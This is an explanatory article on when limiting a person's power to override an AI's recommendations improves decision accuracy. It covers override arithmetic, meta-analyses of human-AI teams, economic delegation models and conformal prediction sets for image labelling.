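# Limiting the human's final say in AI-supported decisions: when it makes them more accurate

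## What it means to limit a person's final say over an AI's advice

In many organisations, an AI system and a person work on the same decision. A judge reads a computed risk score before ruling on bail, a doctor sees a suggested diagnosis, or a planner starts from a program's sales forecast. The AI's output for one case is its recommendation, which can be a label, score, number or action. The person is usually free to follow the recommendation or decide differently, and a decision that differs from it is an override.

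Giving a person the final say lets them catch the AI's mistakes, but it also lets them replace a right recommendation with a wrong decision. If that happens often enough, the person and the AI together do worse than the AI would have done alone. Some organisations and researchers have therefore tried limiting people's freedom to overrule the AI.

Under full control, the person may override the AI in any case, in any direction and by any amount. Under bounded control, the person still decides, but within limits on the available options or on the size, direction, number or kind of overrides. Under automation, the AI's output takes effect without a person deciding the case. The usual measure for comparing these arrangements is joint accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right when the person and AI work together. Complementarity, which some researchers call synergy, means that joint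 accuracy is higher than either the person or the AI achieves alone.

These terms describe the rules, not how people behave under them. A clerk who accepts every recommendation without reading it still has full control. An officer who must write a reason for each override also has full control, although the paperwork may discourage overrides.

### The forms of limit

Limits on overriding come in a handful of forms:

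- A short list of options: the AI narrows the possible labels for a photograph to four, and the person picks one of them.
- A cap on the size of an adjustment: a planner may move the forecast up or down by at most 10%.
- A one-way override: a caseworker may raise a family's risk level but may not lower it.
- A ration of overrides: a probation officer may depart from the recommendation in one case out of ten.
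- A hard stop, meaning a computer block that the user cannot dismiss at the point of decision: prescribing software refuses a dangerous pair of drugs, however sure the doctor is.
- A split of cases between AI and person: the AI's answer takes effect where its confidence is high, and a person decides the rest.

The choice of form matters because each one blocks different overrides. A 10% cap lets the planner make many small changes but rules out the one large change that a factory fire would justify. A ration would allow the large change but stop most of the small ones. A one-way rule builds in a judgement about which kind of error is worse. A split of cases automates some decisions and leaves the rest to people, and it depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. In TechTarget's *Humans and AI*, an architect at the consulting firm Egen describes a client that wanted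 to automate the processing of bank and tax statements, where mistakes were expensive. The firm modelled how confident the AI was in each answer and used this to divide the work between the AI and staff. Some of these forms may not be available where the law requires a person with the power to overrule the system.

### The override arithmetic

Whatever the form, its effect on accuracy comes down to a count:

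final errors = AI errors − errors fixed + errors added

An override fixes an error when the person replaces a wrong recommendation with the right answer, and adds an error when the person replaces a right recommendation with a wrong answer. In yes/no decisions, every override does one or the other, because there is only one other answer to choose. With more than two possible answers, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves the number of errors unchanged.

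In an invented example, an AI gets 850 of 1,000 yes/no cases right. The person overrides 200 of its recommendations, fixing 80 errors and adding 120. If the organisation allows only 50 overrides, the result depends heavily on which 50 remain. If the person keeps the 50 they are surest of, and they tend to be right more often when they are surer, those overrides might fix 35 errors and add 15. If the 50 are drawn at random from the original 200, they will on average fix 20 errors and add 30, the same proportions as before.

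| Arrangement | Overrides | Errors fixed | Errors added | Final errors | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | 200 | 80 | 120 | 190 | 81% |
| No overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 85% |
| The 50 surest overrides | 50 | 35 | 15 | 130 | 87% |
| 50 overrides at random | 50 | 20 | 30 | 160 | 84% |

The gain from a cap depends on which overrides it allows. A cap beats full control if the overrides it blocks would have added more errors than they fixed, and it beats automation if the overrides it allows fix more errors than they add. In the example, allowing only the surest 50 meets both conditions, because the 150 blocked overrides would have fixed 45 errors and added 105, while the 50 allowed overrides fix 20 more errors than they add. Allowing a random 50 meets only the first condition. It cuts the extra errors from 40 to 10, but no random cap on this person could do better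 than the 85% that the AI reaches unaided.

The person's confidence could also be misleading. If the surest 50 overrides fixed 10 errors and added 40, joint accuracy would be 82%. That is still higher than under full control, but lower than if the organisation allowed no overrides. If a person's overrides are mostly right, they raise accuracy, and a random cap loses part of that gain.

The count also gives every error the same weight. Suppose that each error fixed would have done three times as much harm as each error added, as when the fixed errors are mostly missed diseases and the added ones are mostly needless follow-up tests. The 200 overrides then prevent 240 units of harm and cause 120, a net reduction of 120. The surest 50 prevent 105 and cause 15, a net reduction of 90. Full control now does the least harm of the four arrangements, although it has the lowest accuracy.

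### Wrongful override and over-reliance

People who work with AI advice can make two opposite mistakes. A wrongful override replaces a right recommendation with a wrong decision, which happens 120 times in the example. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong recommendation that the person could have corrected. The person in the example let 70 AI errors stand, but these are not necessarily all over-reliance, because some may have been impossible for anyone to spot.

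A limit on overriding can prevent only wrongful overrides, so it does not help someone who already accepts too much of the AI's advice. It also leaves in place some AI errors that the person was ready to correct. In the example, when the person may make only their 50 surest overrides, 115 AI errors stand instead of 70. The limit adds the extra 45, which are not over-reliance because the person saw the problem but was not allowed to act. The cap improves accuracy in the example only because it also prevents 105 wrongful overrides. Some forms of limit also change what the person sees. A short list does this, and a split of cases can do so too, if it hands over the hard ones without a recommendation. If over-reliance falls under such a scheme, it falls because of the change in what the person sees.

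An organisation therefore needs to know which mistake its own staff make, and the evidence differs by setting. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, describes over-reliance in an experiment at Volvo Cars, where almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. A limit on overrides would not have helped those drivers. The column points instead to airline pilots, who learn how each mode of automation can fail and sometimes fly by hand to keep their skills. In criminal justice, by contrast, *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed research on risk scores and found frequent overrides and little sign of over-reliance. Judging whether those overrides were wrong requires counting the errors they fixed and the errors they added, since their frequency alone does not show it.

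### Meehl and the broken leg

The dispute is older than AI. In 1928 the Illinois State Board of Parole published the sociologist Burgess's study of 3,000 offenders. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable for each man. Three prison psychiatrists who made their own forecasts were slightly better than the tally at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable fraction of cases undecided.

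The psychologist Paul Meehl turned such comparisons into a research question in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared experts who weigh the facts in their heads ("clinical" prediction) with fixed formulas that combine them ("statistical" prediction). In each of the roughly 20 studies he had, the formula did as well as the expert or better. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl (1996) reported a tally of 136 studies on health and human behaviour in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two were about equal in another 64, and the expert was clearly more accurate in 8. "Clearly" meant a gap of roughly the size of 60% versus 50% correct. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information used in the formula and more.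 The eight exceptions had no field or type of expert in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance combined with the experts' extra information.

This record is strong evidence that a formula usually combines facts at least as well as an expert does. It is weaker evidence about overriding, because it compares an expert alone with a formula alone, whereas an expert who overrides sees the formula's answer and departs from it in a few chosen cases. Grove and Meehl also excluded comparisons in which the experts could pass on difficult cases while the formula had to predict them all. This was reasonable, since experts who skip the hard cases look better than they are, but it means that the tally doesn't measure how well experts do when they make predictions only where they feel sure.

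Meehl supplied the classic argument for letting people have a say. Suppose a formula gives a high chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows him has just learned that he broke his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the formula. The broken leg is private information, meaning a fact relevant to the case that the person has and the AI lacks. The example is unusually clear because a broken leg is too rare for a formula to have learned from, is impossible to mistake, and all but settles the outcome.

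Most of what people notice about a case is not clearly relevant or irrelevant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi sort what reaches a judge into recorded facts that a risk score can also use, relevant facts that only the judge sees, and noise. Remorse or a gang tattoo might be a relevant fact outside the data, while demeanour and the judge's own fatigue are mostly noise. But a misleading impression can feel just like a relevant fact to the person who has it. An ideal limit would let people act on the relevant facts only they can see, but not on misleading impressions. It takes a formal model to work out whether a cruder limit can still help someone who has private information.

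### What experiments on joint accuracy have found

The standard reference on experiments in which people work with an AI is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). This meta-analysis pools the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes only papers that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reports 370 effect sizes as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average performances divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

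People working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). There was a loss (g = −0.27) when people chose among set options, which is the kind of task that matters for overrides. There was a gain (g = 0.19) when they created text or images, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

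Results differed most by whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone. The combination beat both when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiment, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Compared with always following the AI, people's overrides added a net four errors per hundred hotel reviews and removed a net 17 per hundred bird pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI.

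In more than 95% of these systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The result therefore applies mostly to arrangements close to full human control. It gives a reason to try limiting that control where the AI performs better than the person, but it hardly tests such limits. Only three of the experiments fixed in advance which sub-tasks went to the AI and which to the person. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether this division helped or hurt.

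The average also hides wide differences between studies, and there were early signs that it might be out of date. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the overall loss disappears when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the original analysis by the same three authors. It covers only generative AI, which produces text or images, and draws on 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost all of them new. The person and AI together do better than the person alone, with an effect size of 0.53. They do worse than the better of the two working alone, with an effect size of −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments. This second comparison rests on just 171 of the effect sizes, because most studies never measured the AI alone.

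Combinations did better when the person and the AI divided the work, such as by taking different sub-tasks. This is consistent with the case for dividing it, but the analysis was exploratory, and studies that divide the work may differ in other ways. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the update. The authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as small checks. Still, two nearly separate bodies of research now support the same conclusion, which makes it hard to argue that better AI systems removed the problem on their own.

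A more hopeful reading is that people did poorly because the experiments gave them little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the original meta-analysis. The typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their decisions were right. Only 10 of the 74 gave such feedback. Compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, the two together had an average effect size of 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its recommendations (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). No study varied feedback within a single experiment, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. If Berger and colleagues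 are right, some wrongful overrides come from inexperience, and an organisation could reduce them by telling people how their past overrides turned out. This would not help where the correct answer becomes known only years later or never.

### Consistency as a separate goal

An organisation may want a limit even if it does not improve accuracy. Two people given the same case and the same recommendation may decide differently because one overrides it and the other does not, so the outcome for an applicant or patient can depend on who was on duty. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes an ideal for courts in which a judge reaches the same decision when given the same information again, and different judges agree when given similar information. In that study, models that described one judge's decisions well made many more errors on two other judges' decisions. In *Preventive Care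 Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), doctors and language models rated the same patient scenarios, and the doctors' ratings varied more. Across four scenarios, the standard deviation ranged from 0.77 to 1.39 for the doctors and from 0.40 to 0.55 for the models.

In the invented example, two reviewers can be equally accurate and still disagree often. Suppose each overrides the AI in 200 of the 1,000 cases and ends up at 81% accuracy. They agree on every case if they override the same 200, but disagree on 300 if they have only 50 overrides in common. Limiting each reviewer to 50 overrides would cap their disagreement at 100 cases. Because that cap holds whether or not the remaining overrides are correct, consistency is much easier to guarantee than accuracy.

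Consistency can also be worthless, as when a reviewer answers "no" to everything. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) shows a milder version in simulated hospital panels of AI agents. With a neutral chair, three runs of the same case all agreed only half the time. Giving the chair an autocratic or an avoidant personality raised agreement, but mainly by pushing nearly all the rulings to one side. Once corrected for the agreement that such lopsided rulings produce by chance, consistency was not clearly better than with the neutral chair.

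Some limits create inconsistencies of their own. An officer who has used up the month's ration of overrides must accept a recommendation on the 30th that they would have overruled on the 3rd, so the outcome also depends on the date. Automation is fully consistent only if the system gives the same answer to the same case every time, and generative AI often does not.

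## Why a limit can help even when the person knows things the AI does not

People can have private information and still make an AI's recommendations worse. They may read too much into what they know, so each override mixes real insight with guesswork. Or they may judge the case correctly but want a different outcome from the organisation. A simple model of each problem gives a rough idea of how much a limit can help and when it doesn't help at all.

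### When the person's adjustments are noisy

Suppose an AI forecasts a shop's weekly sales and the manager may adjust the forecast. Actual sales differ from the AI's forecast by s + u, where s is the part the manager knows something about, such as a street festival on Saturday, and u is the part nobody could have foreseen. The manager adjusts the forecast by s + n, where n is error from sources such as a good mood or a vivid memory of last week's rush. The three quantities are unrelated and each averages zero. Their variances, which measure how widely they scatter, are 4 for s, 9 for n and 16 for u.

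Mean squared error, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. If the manager makes no adjustment, the gap is s + u and the error is 4 + 16 = 20. If the shop uses the whole adjustment, it removes s but adds n, and the error is 16 + 9 = 25. The forecasts get worse even though the manager does know something. Adjusting in full helps only if var(s) is larger than var(n). The unforeseeable part adds 16 either way, so it does not affect the choice.

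The shop can beat both results by using only a fraction k of each adjustment:

mean squared error = 4(1 − k)² + 9k² + 16

The best fraction is var(s) / (var(s) + var(n)), which here is 4/13, or about 0.31. It brings the error down to about 18.8.

A cap on adjustments does the same thing more crudely, since it reduces large adjustments and leaves small ones unchanged. If s and n follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, the best cap lets the manager move the forecast by up to about 1.1 in either direction. The error is then about 19.1, which achieves nearly three-quarters of the available gain. With a cap of 2 the error is 19.5, and a cap looser than about 2.5 is worse than allowing no adjustments.

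This assumes that the manager trusts their hunches too much. A manager who knew how noisy their hunches were would scale them back unprompted. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same formula for how an ideal decision-maker treats a noisy signal. If the shop applied its own fraction to this manager's already reduced adjustment, the error would rise from 18.8 to about 19.4. An organisation therefore needs to know how much its staff already discount their own impressions before it sets such a limit.

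Noise also matters when people choose from a list. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver with three possible routes. When she sees all three, she picks her best route 90% of the time and otherwise mistakes the second-best for it. If a navigation app offers only her best and third-best routes, she always chooses correctly, because the route she confuses with the best is gone. The app helps her because it ranks the routes differently than she does. But the benefit depends on which route the app removes. If it offered her best and second-best routes, she would still be right only 90% of the time, and if it left out her best route, she would always be wrong.

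An organisation could also reduce noise by choosing which facts the person sees, without limiting their final say. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, tested this in a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes. The simulated decision-maker did better with up to ten features chosen separately for each home than with all 43. Real people may not use the highlighted features as well as the simulated decision-maker did.

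### When the person wants a different outcome

Economists call the other problem the delegation problem, and Bengt Holmström set it out in 1977. An organisation leaves a decision to someone who knows the case better but has a consistent bias, such as a regional manager who always wants a slightly bigger budget than headquarters does. The organisation cannot use pay to correct the bias, so it can only choose which decisions to permit.

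In the standard version, the right decision is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The person knows it exactly but prefers a decision that is higher by b. The organisation knows b but not the right decision, and its loss is the squared gap between the decision taken and the right one. Take b = 0.2:

- Under full control, the decision is always 0.2 too high, so the loss is 0.2² = 0.040.
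- With no discretion, the organisation always picks the midpoint, 0.5, and the expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.
- With a cap at 1 − b = 0.8, the person still goes 0.2 too high whenever the right decision is below 0.6. Above 0.6 they would like more than 0.8 and have to settle for 0.8. The expected loss is 0.024 from the lower cases plus about 0.005 from the upper ones, or about 0.029.

The cap works because, when a person runs into it, the organisation learns that the right decision lies between 0.6 and 1, and 0.8 is its best guess for that range. In *Benefiting from Bias*, Ball and Gao (2023) state that, in general, the best cap is the decision the organisation would choose if it knew only that the cap binds.

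*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the loss under the best cap as b² − (4/3)b³, for any bias b up to one half. The table applies this formula to four levels of bias.

| Bias b | Loss under full control | Loss with no discretion | Best cap | Loss under the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
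| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

For any bias between 0 and 0.5, the cap works better than both alternatives. It adds little when the bias is small, because full control already works well. At 0.5 the cap is so low that the person always chooses 0.5 and has no real choice.

If headquarters instead asks the person for the right number and decides centrally, a person who expects it to subtract 0.2 will add another 0.2 to their report. In Jain and Roy's analysis of this kind of advice, a person with a bias of 0.2 can convey only whether the right decision lies in the lowest tenth of the range. The expected loss is then about 0.061, which is twice the loss under the cap and more than the loss under full control.

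Melumad and Shibano (1991) found that a continuous range of permitted decisions is still best when the bias varies from case to case, as long as it does not vary too sharply. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) allowed more general preferences and found that such a range is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

### What changes as the AI improves

In the delegation model, an AI helps by narrowing the range in which the right decision could lie. When b is 0.2, full control still gives an average squared error of 0.040, because the person goes 0.2 too high wherever the range is. If the remaining range has width w and every value in it is again equally likely, always taking the midpoint gives an average squared error of w²/12, which falls quickly as the AI improves.

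When w is 0.6, the midpoint gives a loss of 0.030, which is already lower than under full control, but the best cap gives a loss of only 0.022. When w is 0.4, the midpoint and the best cap both give a loss of 0.013, so letting the person choose has no value. The same is true whenever w is 2b or less. When w is above 2b, the person's decisions under the best cap span a range of w − 2b, so the limit should tighten as the AI gets better and w shrinks.

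For a bias of 0.2, automation beats full control once w falls below about 0.69, but a cap beats automation until w falls to 0.4. An organisation that compared only full control with automation would therefore remove the person when w is between 0.4 and about 0.69, even though a cap would work better.

A more accurate AI does not always mean a smaller w, because the width measures only the uncertainty that the person could resolve. An AI might halve its errors by learning from better sales data and still have no information about the street festival. Similarly, in the noise model, reducing the unforeseeable part u makes the forecasts better but leaves the best weight on the manager's adjustment at 0.31. If the AI instead gets most of the manager's information, so that var(s) falls from 4 to 1, the best weight drops to 0.1 and the manager's input reduces the error only from 17 to 16.9.

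Training or better incentives can also reduce the bias. If w is 0.4 and they halve the bias to 0.1, the best cap cuts the loss from 0.013 to about 0.007, and discretion is worth allowing again. The 2b threshold also applies only to decisions taken one at a time. According to *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022), a shared budget across two decisions can preserve some useful discretion even when the bias is so large that separate limits would remove all of it. A person who wants both numbers higher has to lower one to raise the other, and so has a reason to use the budget where the case for a higher number is stronger.

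### What the delegation model takes for granted

In the model, the organisation knows the size and direction of the person's bias. If it puts a cap of 0.8 on someone who has no bias, the expected loss rises from zero to about 0.003. The same cap reduces the expected loss by 0.011 when the bias is 0.2, so a mild mistake of this kind may be tolerable. If the person in fact leans low, the cap has no effect. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers an organisation that does not know how often each kind of case arises, and lets the bias vary from case to case. The best rule in that setting always permits certain default decisions and randomly sets how much further the person may go.

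The model also assumes that the mix of cases is known and does not change. Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, shows that the best limit depends on this assumption. Suppose the right decision is 0.4 in half of cases and 0.9 in the other half, and the person prefers a decision that is 0.1 too high. If they can choose only 0.4 or 0.9, they make the right decision every time, because 0.4 is the closer option when they want 0.5, and 0.9 is the closer option when they want 1. The best cap, 0.9, still lets them choose 0.5 when 0.4 is right, for an expected loss of 0.005. When the organisation knows only the average of the cases, Jia finds that the best protection against the worst possible mix is to draw the cap at random and tell the person what it is before they decide. That rule would be hard to defend to two applicants whose cases were decided under different caps.

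The most important assumption in practice may be that the person already knows the right decision. Usually they have to work it out by reading the file, phoning the supplier or examining the patient. Whether they do so depends partly on whether they can use what they find.

### Authority and effort

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that must give the final decision on a project to either a person or an AI. The AI identifies the best project with some probability and no extra effort, while the person can identify it only by making an effort. Whichever has authority uses its own findings if it has any and otherwise follows the other's suggestion.

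The person works harder when they have the final say, because their own findings then always count. Without it, their findings matter only when the AI has found nothing, so they are tempted to put in less effort. The organisation has to weigh that lost effort against the risk that a person with the final say will choose the project they like best.

Suppose the AI succeeds 60% of the time, and the person succeeds 70% of the time with authority but 40% without it. If the person's favourite project is worth 90% as much to the organisation as the best one, the model gives an expected value of 0.81 under human authority and 0.74 under AI authority, where 1 is the value of always choosing the best project. If the favourite is worth only 70% as much, AI authority is better, with an expected value of 0.71 compared with 0.67 under human authority. How well the person's interests match the organisation's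 can therefore determine who should have authority, even when neither the person nor the AI becomes more accurate.

A better AI can even leave the organisation worse off. In one version of the model, a person without an AI would always find out which project to choose, but their success rate drops by one percentage point for every point the AI's rises. If the person's favourite project is worth 90% as much as the best one, the organisation gets 0.90 from the person alone but only 0.84 after giving authority to an AI that is right 80% of the time. Effort rarely falls in such exact proportion, and Athey and colleagues state conditions under which a more reliable AI always helps. Testing a limit by replaying past cases would miss any drop in effort, because the replays hold the person's effort fixed.

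Athey and colleagues consider only whether the human or the AI should have authority, not limits on the human's authority. Ball and Gao study such limits for a person who must work to learn about the case. The best rule often keeps the cap but, when the bias is small, also forbids decisions close to the one an uninformed person would make. This gives the person a reason to learn about the case, because otherwise they have to choose something too high or too low without knowing which is right.

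A typical cap around an AI's recommendation gives people less reason to investigate a case. It permits the decisions that someone who had not looked at the case would be happy with, and blocks the large departures from the recommendation that might have made investigating worthwhile. The cap may still be worth having, but the 0.029 in the delegation model overstates its benefit if people stop investigating.

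### One limit for people who differ

The models describe one person, while organisations usually write one rule for everybody. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) examines what may be lost by doing so. Radiologists who differ in how often they diagnose pneumonia may differ in skill, meaning diagnostic accuracy, as well as in caution, so a common guideline may not be the right remedy. The study separated skill from caution by using the near-random assignment of patients to radiologists, which makes the groups of patients comparable. It covered more than 4 million potential cases, according to SIEPR, the Stanford economic policy institute where two of the three researchers are senior fellows. Differences in skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases.

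The radiologist study shows that professionals doing the same job can differ a great deal in how good their judgement is, but it does not measure the effect of a limit, because the radiologists were not overruling an AI. The noise model can illustrate how a limit affects people who differ in this way. Suppose one manager's noise has a variance of 1 and another's has a variance of 17, which average to the 9 used above. The best common weight is still 0.31. Compared with full control, it cuts the weaker manager's error from 33 to 19.5 but raises the better manager's from 17 to 18. The average error across the two is 25 under full control, 18.8 with the common weight and 18.0 with separate weights.

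Judges making bail decisions vary in a similar way, and a minority of them override well. Giving such people more freedom to override would require a record of their overrides and outcomes long enough to tell skill from luck. An organisation where each person decides few cases, or where outcomes are known only years later, may have to apply the same rule to everyone, even though it holds back the best people.

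### When the AI's errors change or come together

Different people tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out across an organisation. If every branch uses the same AI, they can all make the same mistake on the same day. Limits on overriding the AI make this worse because they stop the branches from correcting the mistake.

Suppose the shop's AI starts forecasting 5 too low every week because a competitor across the road has closed. The manager sees this and adds 5 to every adjustment. With no adjustments allowed, the mean squared error jumps from 20 to 45. With the weight of 0.31, previously the best choice, it is about 30.7. Full control, previously the worst arrangement, is now the best because its error stays at 25. Athey and colleagues mention the same kind of advantage for people in novel or unusual circumstances, such as a driver who meets an odd street layout around construction.

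The organisation could relax the limit if it notices that conditions have changed. The earliest sign is often the overrides that people wanted to make, since many managers are unlikely to hit the cap in the same direction by chance. If the software rejects out-of-range entries without recording them, the organisation loses that evidence.

### Rare, severe errors

Average accuracy gives little weight to errors that almost never happen. Suppose a cap applies to 10,000 decisions a year. It prevents 300 minor errors that would have cost £100 each, but once a year it stops someone from correcting an error that costs £1 million. The organisation makes 299 fewer errors and is £970,000 worse off. A trial on 1,000 of those decisions, chosen at random, has a 90% chance of missing the expensive case, so the cap would probably pass. Measuring squared error instead of counting errors would help only if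 the trial included that case.

This is a strong objection to caps on the size of corrections, because a severe error usually needs a large correction. It is weaker as a general defence of full control, because it assumes that the person would have caught the error. People supervising a reliable system often miss the rare failure, as the drivers in the Volvo experiment did. People also make catastrophic mistakes of their own, and a cap on size blocks some of those. The case for full control depends on how many severe errors people fix and how many they add, and few organisations have enough cases of either to compare them.

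An organisation can keep the cap for ordinary cases and allow larger overrides with a second person's approval. This works only if the second person is available in time and reviews each request before signing. If approval becomes routine, people will also get approval for the ordinary overrides that the cap was meant to stop.

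## Image labelling from a short list chosen by the AI

The driver choosing between three routes did better when the app removed the one she mistook for the best. To do the same across thousands of cases, an organisation needs a rule for removing options and some assurance about how often it will remove the right one. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that provides both. It works with any classifier, an AI that gives each possible label a probability. It uses those probabilities to build a prediction set, a short list of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time.

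### How the method builds the list

The method needs a calibration set, which is a batch of images whose right labels the organisation already knows. It then takes three steps:

1. Score every calibration image. The score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right label, so a high score means that the classifier rated the right label as unlikely.
2. Choose how often the list may miss the right label (a rate called α) and find the matching threshold. With m calibration images in order of score, the threshold is the score in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 images and a miss rate of 10%, that is the 90th smallest score.
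3. For a new image, score every label as 1 minus its probability, and keep each label that scores no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.88, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.12 to make the list. The new image is a blurry photograph of a cat, and the classifier produces these invented numbers:

| Label | Probability | Score | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
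| Dog | 0.46 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Cat | 0.27 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Bear | 0.15 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Elephant | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |
| 12 other labels | under 0.01 each | over 0.99 each | No |

The classifier's first choice, dog, is wrong, but a person choosing from dog, cat and bear can still pick the correct label, cat. For a clear photograph, where one label has a probability of 0.97, the list would contain only that label. A longer list therefore indicates that the classifier is less certain.

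The 90% rate follows from a ranking argument. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 calibration images, the score of its right label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and the list includes the right label whenever it is. The rate is an average over all images, so the list could contain the right label for nearly all the easy images and far fewer of the hard ones. The argument fails if the new images differ systematically from the calibration images.

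A lower miss rate gives longer lists. At a 5% miss rate, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, and if that is 0.96, the list also includes elephant. At 40%, the threshold is the 60th smallest score, and if that is 0.60, the list includes only dog. For any image, the longer lists include every label on the shorter ones.

### A forced choice against an "Other" option

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested such lists on 1,200 photographs distorted with visual noise. Each showed one of 16 things, such as a dog, a truck or an oven. The 2,751 people they recruited through the online platform Prolific gave 194,407 answers. People choosing from all 16 labels were right 76.0% of the time, while the classifier was right 84.8% of the time on the 1,080 images outside its calibration set.

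The strict version gave people bounded control, since they had to choose a label from the list. Adding an "Other" option, which let them pick any of the remaining labels, gave people full control in the lenient version. Both versions used the same lists, so comparing them isolates the effect of forbidding people to choose a label outside the list. The studies behind the meta-analyses could rarely isolate this effect.

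The strict version was more accurate at every competitive miss rate. The gap closed only at very high miss rates, where the threshold was so hard to pass that often no label did. When the list was empty, people in both versions chose from all 16 labels.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez plot the accuracy at each setting but don't state the best figure. A later simulation in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough idea of it. The simulated person labelled the same kind of image correctly 77.1% of the time alone, and 91.9% of the time with strict lists from a classifier that scored 85.7%. That would be clear complementarity, but the model tends to overestimate how well real people do with such lists, so the true figure is probably lower.

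The designers argue for the strict version because it does not depend on people knowing when to distrust the list. When most lists contain the right label, even a small tendency to leave them can lose more right answers than it gains. Suppose, as an invented example, that the list contains the right label for 950 of 1,000 images. People with an "Other" option use it on 40 of those 950 and are wrong each time, although they would have labelled 30 of those 40 correctly from the list. They also use it on 30 of the 50 images where the list lacks the right label, and find that label 15 times. Removing "Other" would save 30 right answers and lose 15, a net gain of 15.

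The appendix to the 2023 study gives a similar explanation, based on the lenient version's results. People consistently chose a correct label from outside the list less often than they chose a wrong label when the correct one was on the list. But some of those wrong labels were also on the list, and the strict version allows them too, so counting them overstates how many mistakes the ban could prevent. The direct comparison of accuracy is better evidence.

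The experiment's conditions also favoured a ban on answers outside the AI's list. Participants saw only the picture the classifier saw, whereas a doctor may also know that a patient has just returned from the tropics. They were members of the public labelling everyday objects, and the study used one dataset at one level of distortion. The classifier, VGG-19, is a design from the mid-2010s, and a much better one might leave people little to add. Every image showed one of sixteen known kinds of object, and a strict list would have forced everyone to mislabel any other kind. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for studies with professionals such as doctors, but note that these would be expensive, and their own study cost £7,150 with lay participants.

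Some later work extends the method without repeating this comparison. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) observes that the earlier studies all paired one model with one person. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) uses the lists to select which of several people's answers to count for each image. It reports better accuracy than simpler ways of selecting people, though the test was a simulation that reused labels people had given earlier. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) applies the idea to sequences of actions.

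### When the list is only advice

A list may help people even if they can ignore it. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested this in a preregistered randomised trial with 450 people, all of whom could choose any label. The participants named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in Reddit comments, or classified names in Wikipedia sentences. Some saw no list, some always saw the classifier's top three labels, and some saw a conformal list that contained the right label about as often as the top three did.

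People with conformal lists were more accurate than the other two groups on all three tasks. Those lists averaged fewer than three labels, and people could tell from their length how sure the classifier was. On the emotion task, people scored 59.1% with conformal lists and 55.4% with the top three labels, but the classifier alone scored 67.2%. The classifier was also more accurate than people on the Wikipedia sentences. People with a list did better than the classifier only on the photographs, where people without a list also did better than it.

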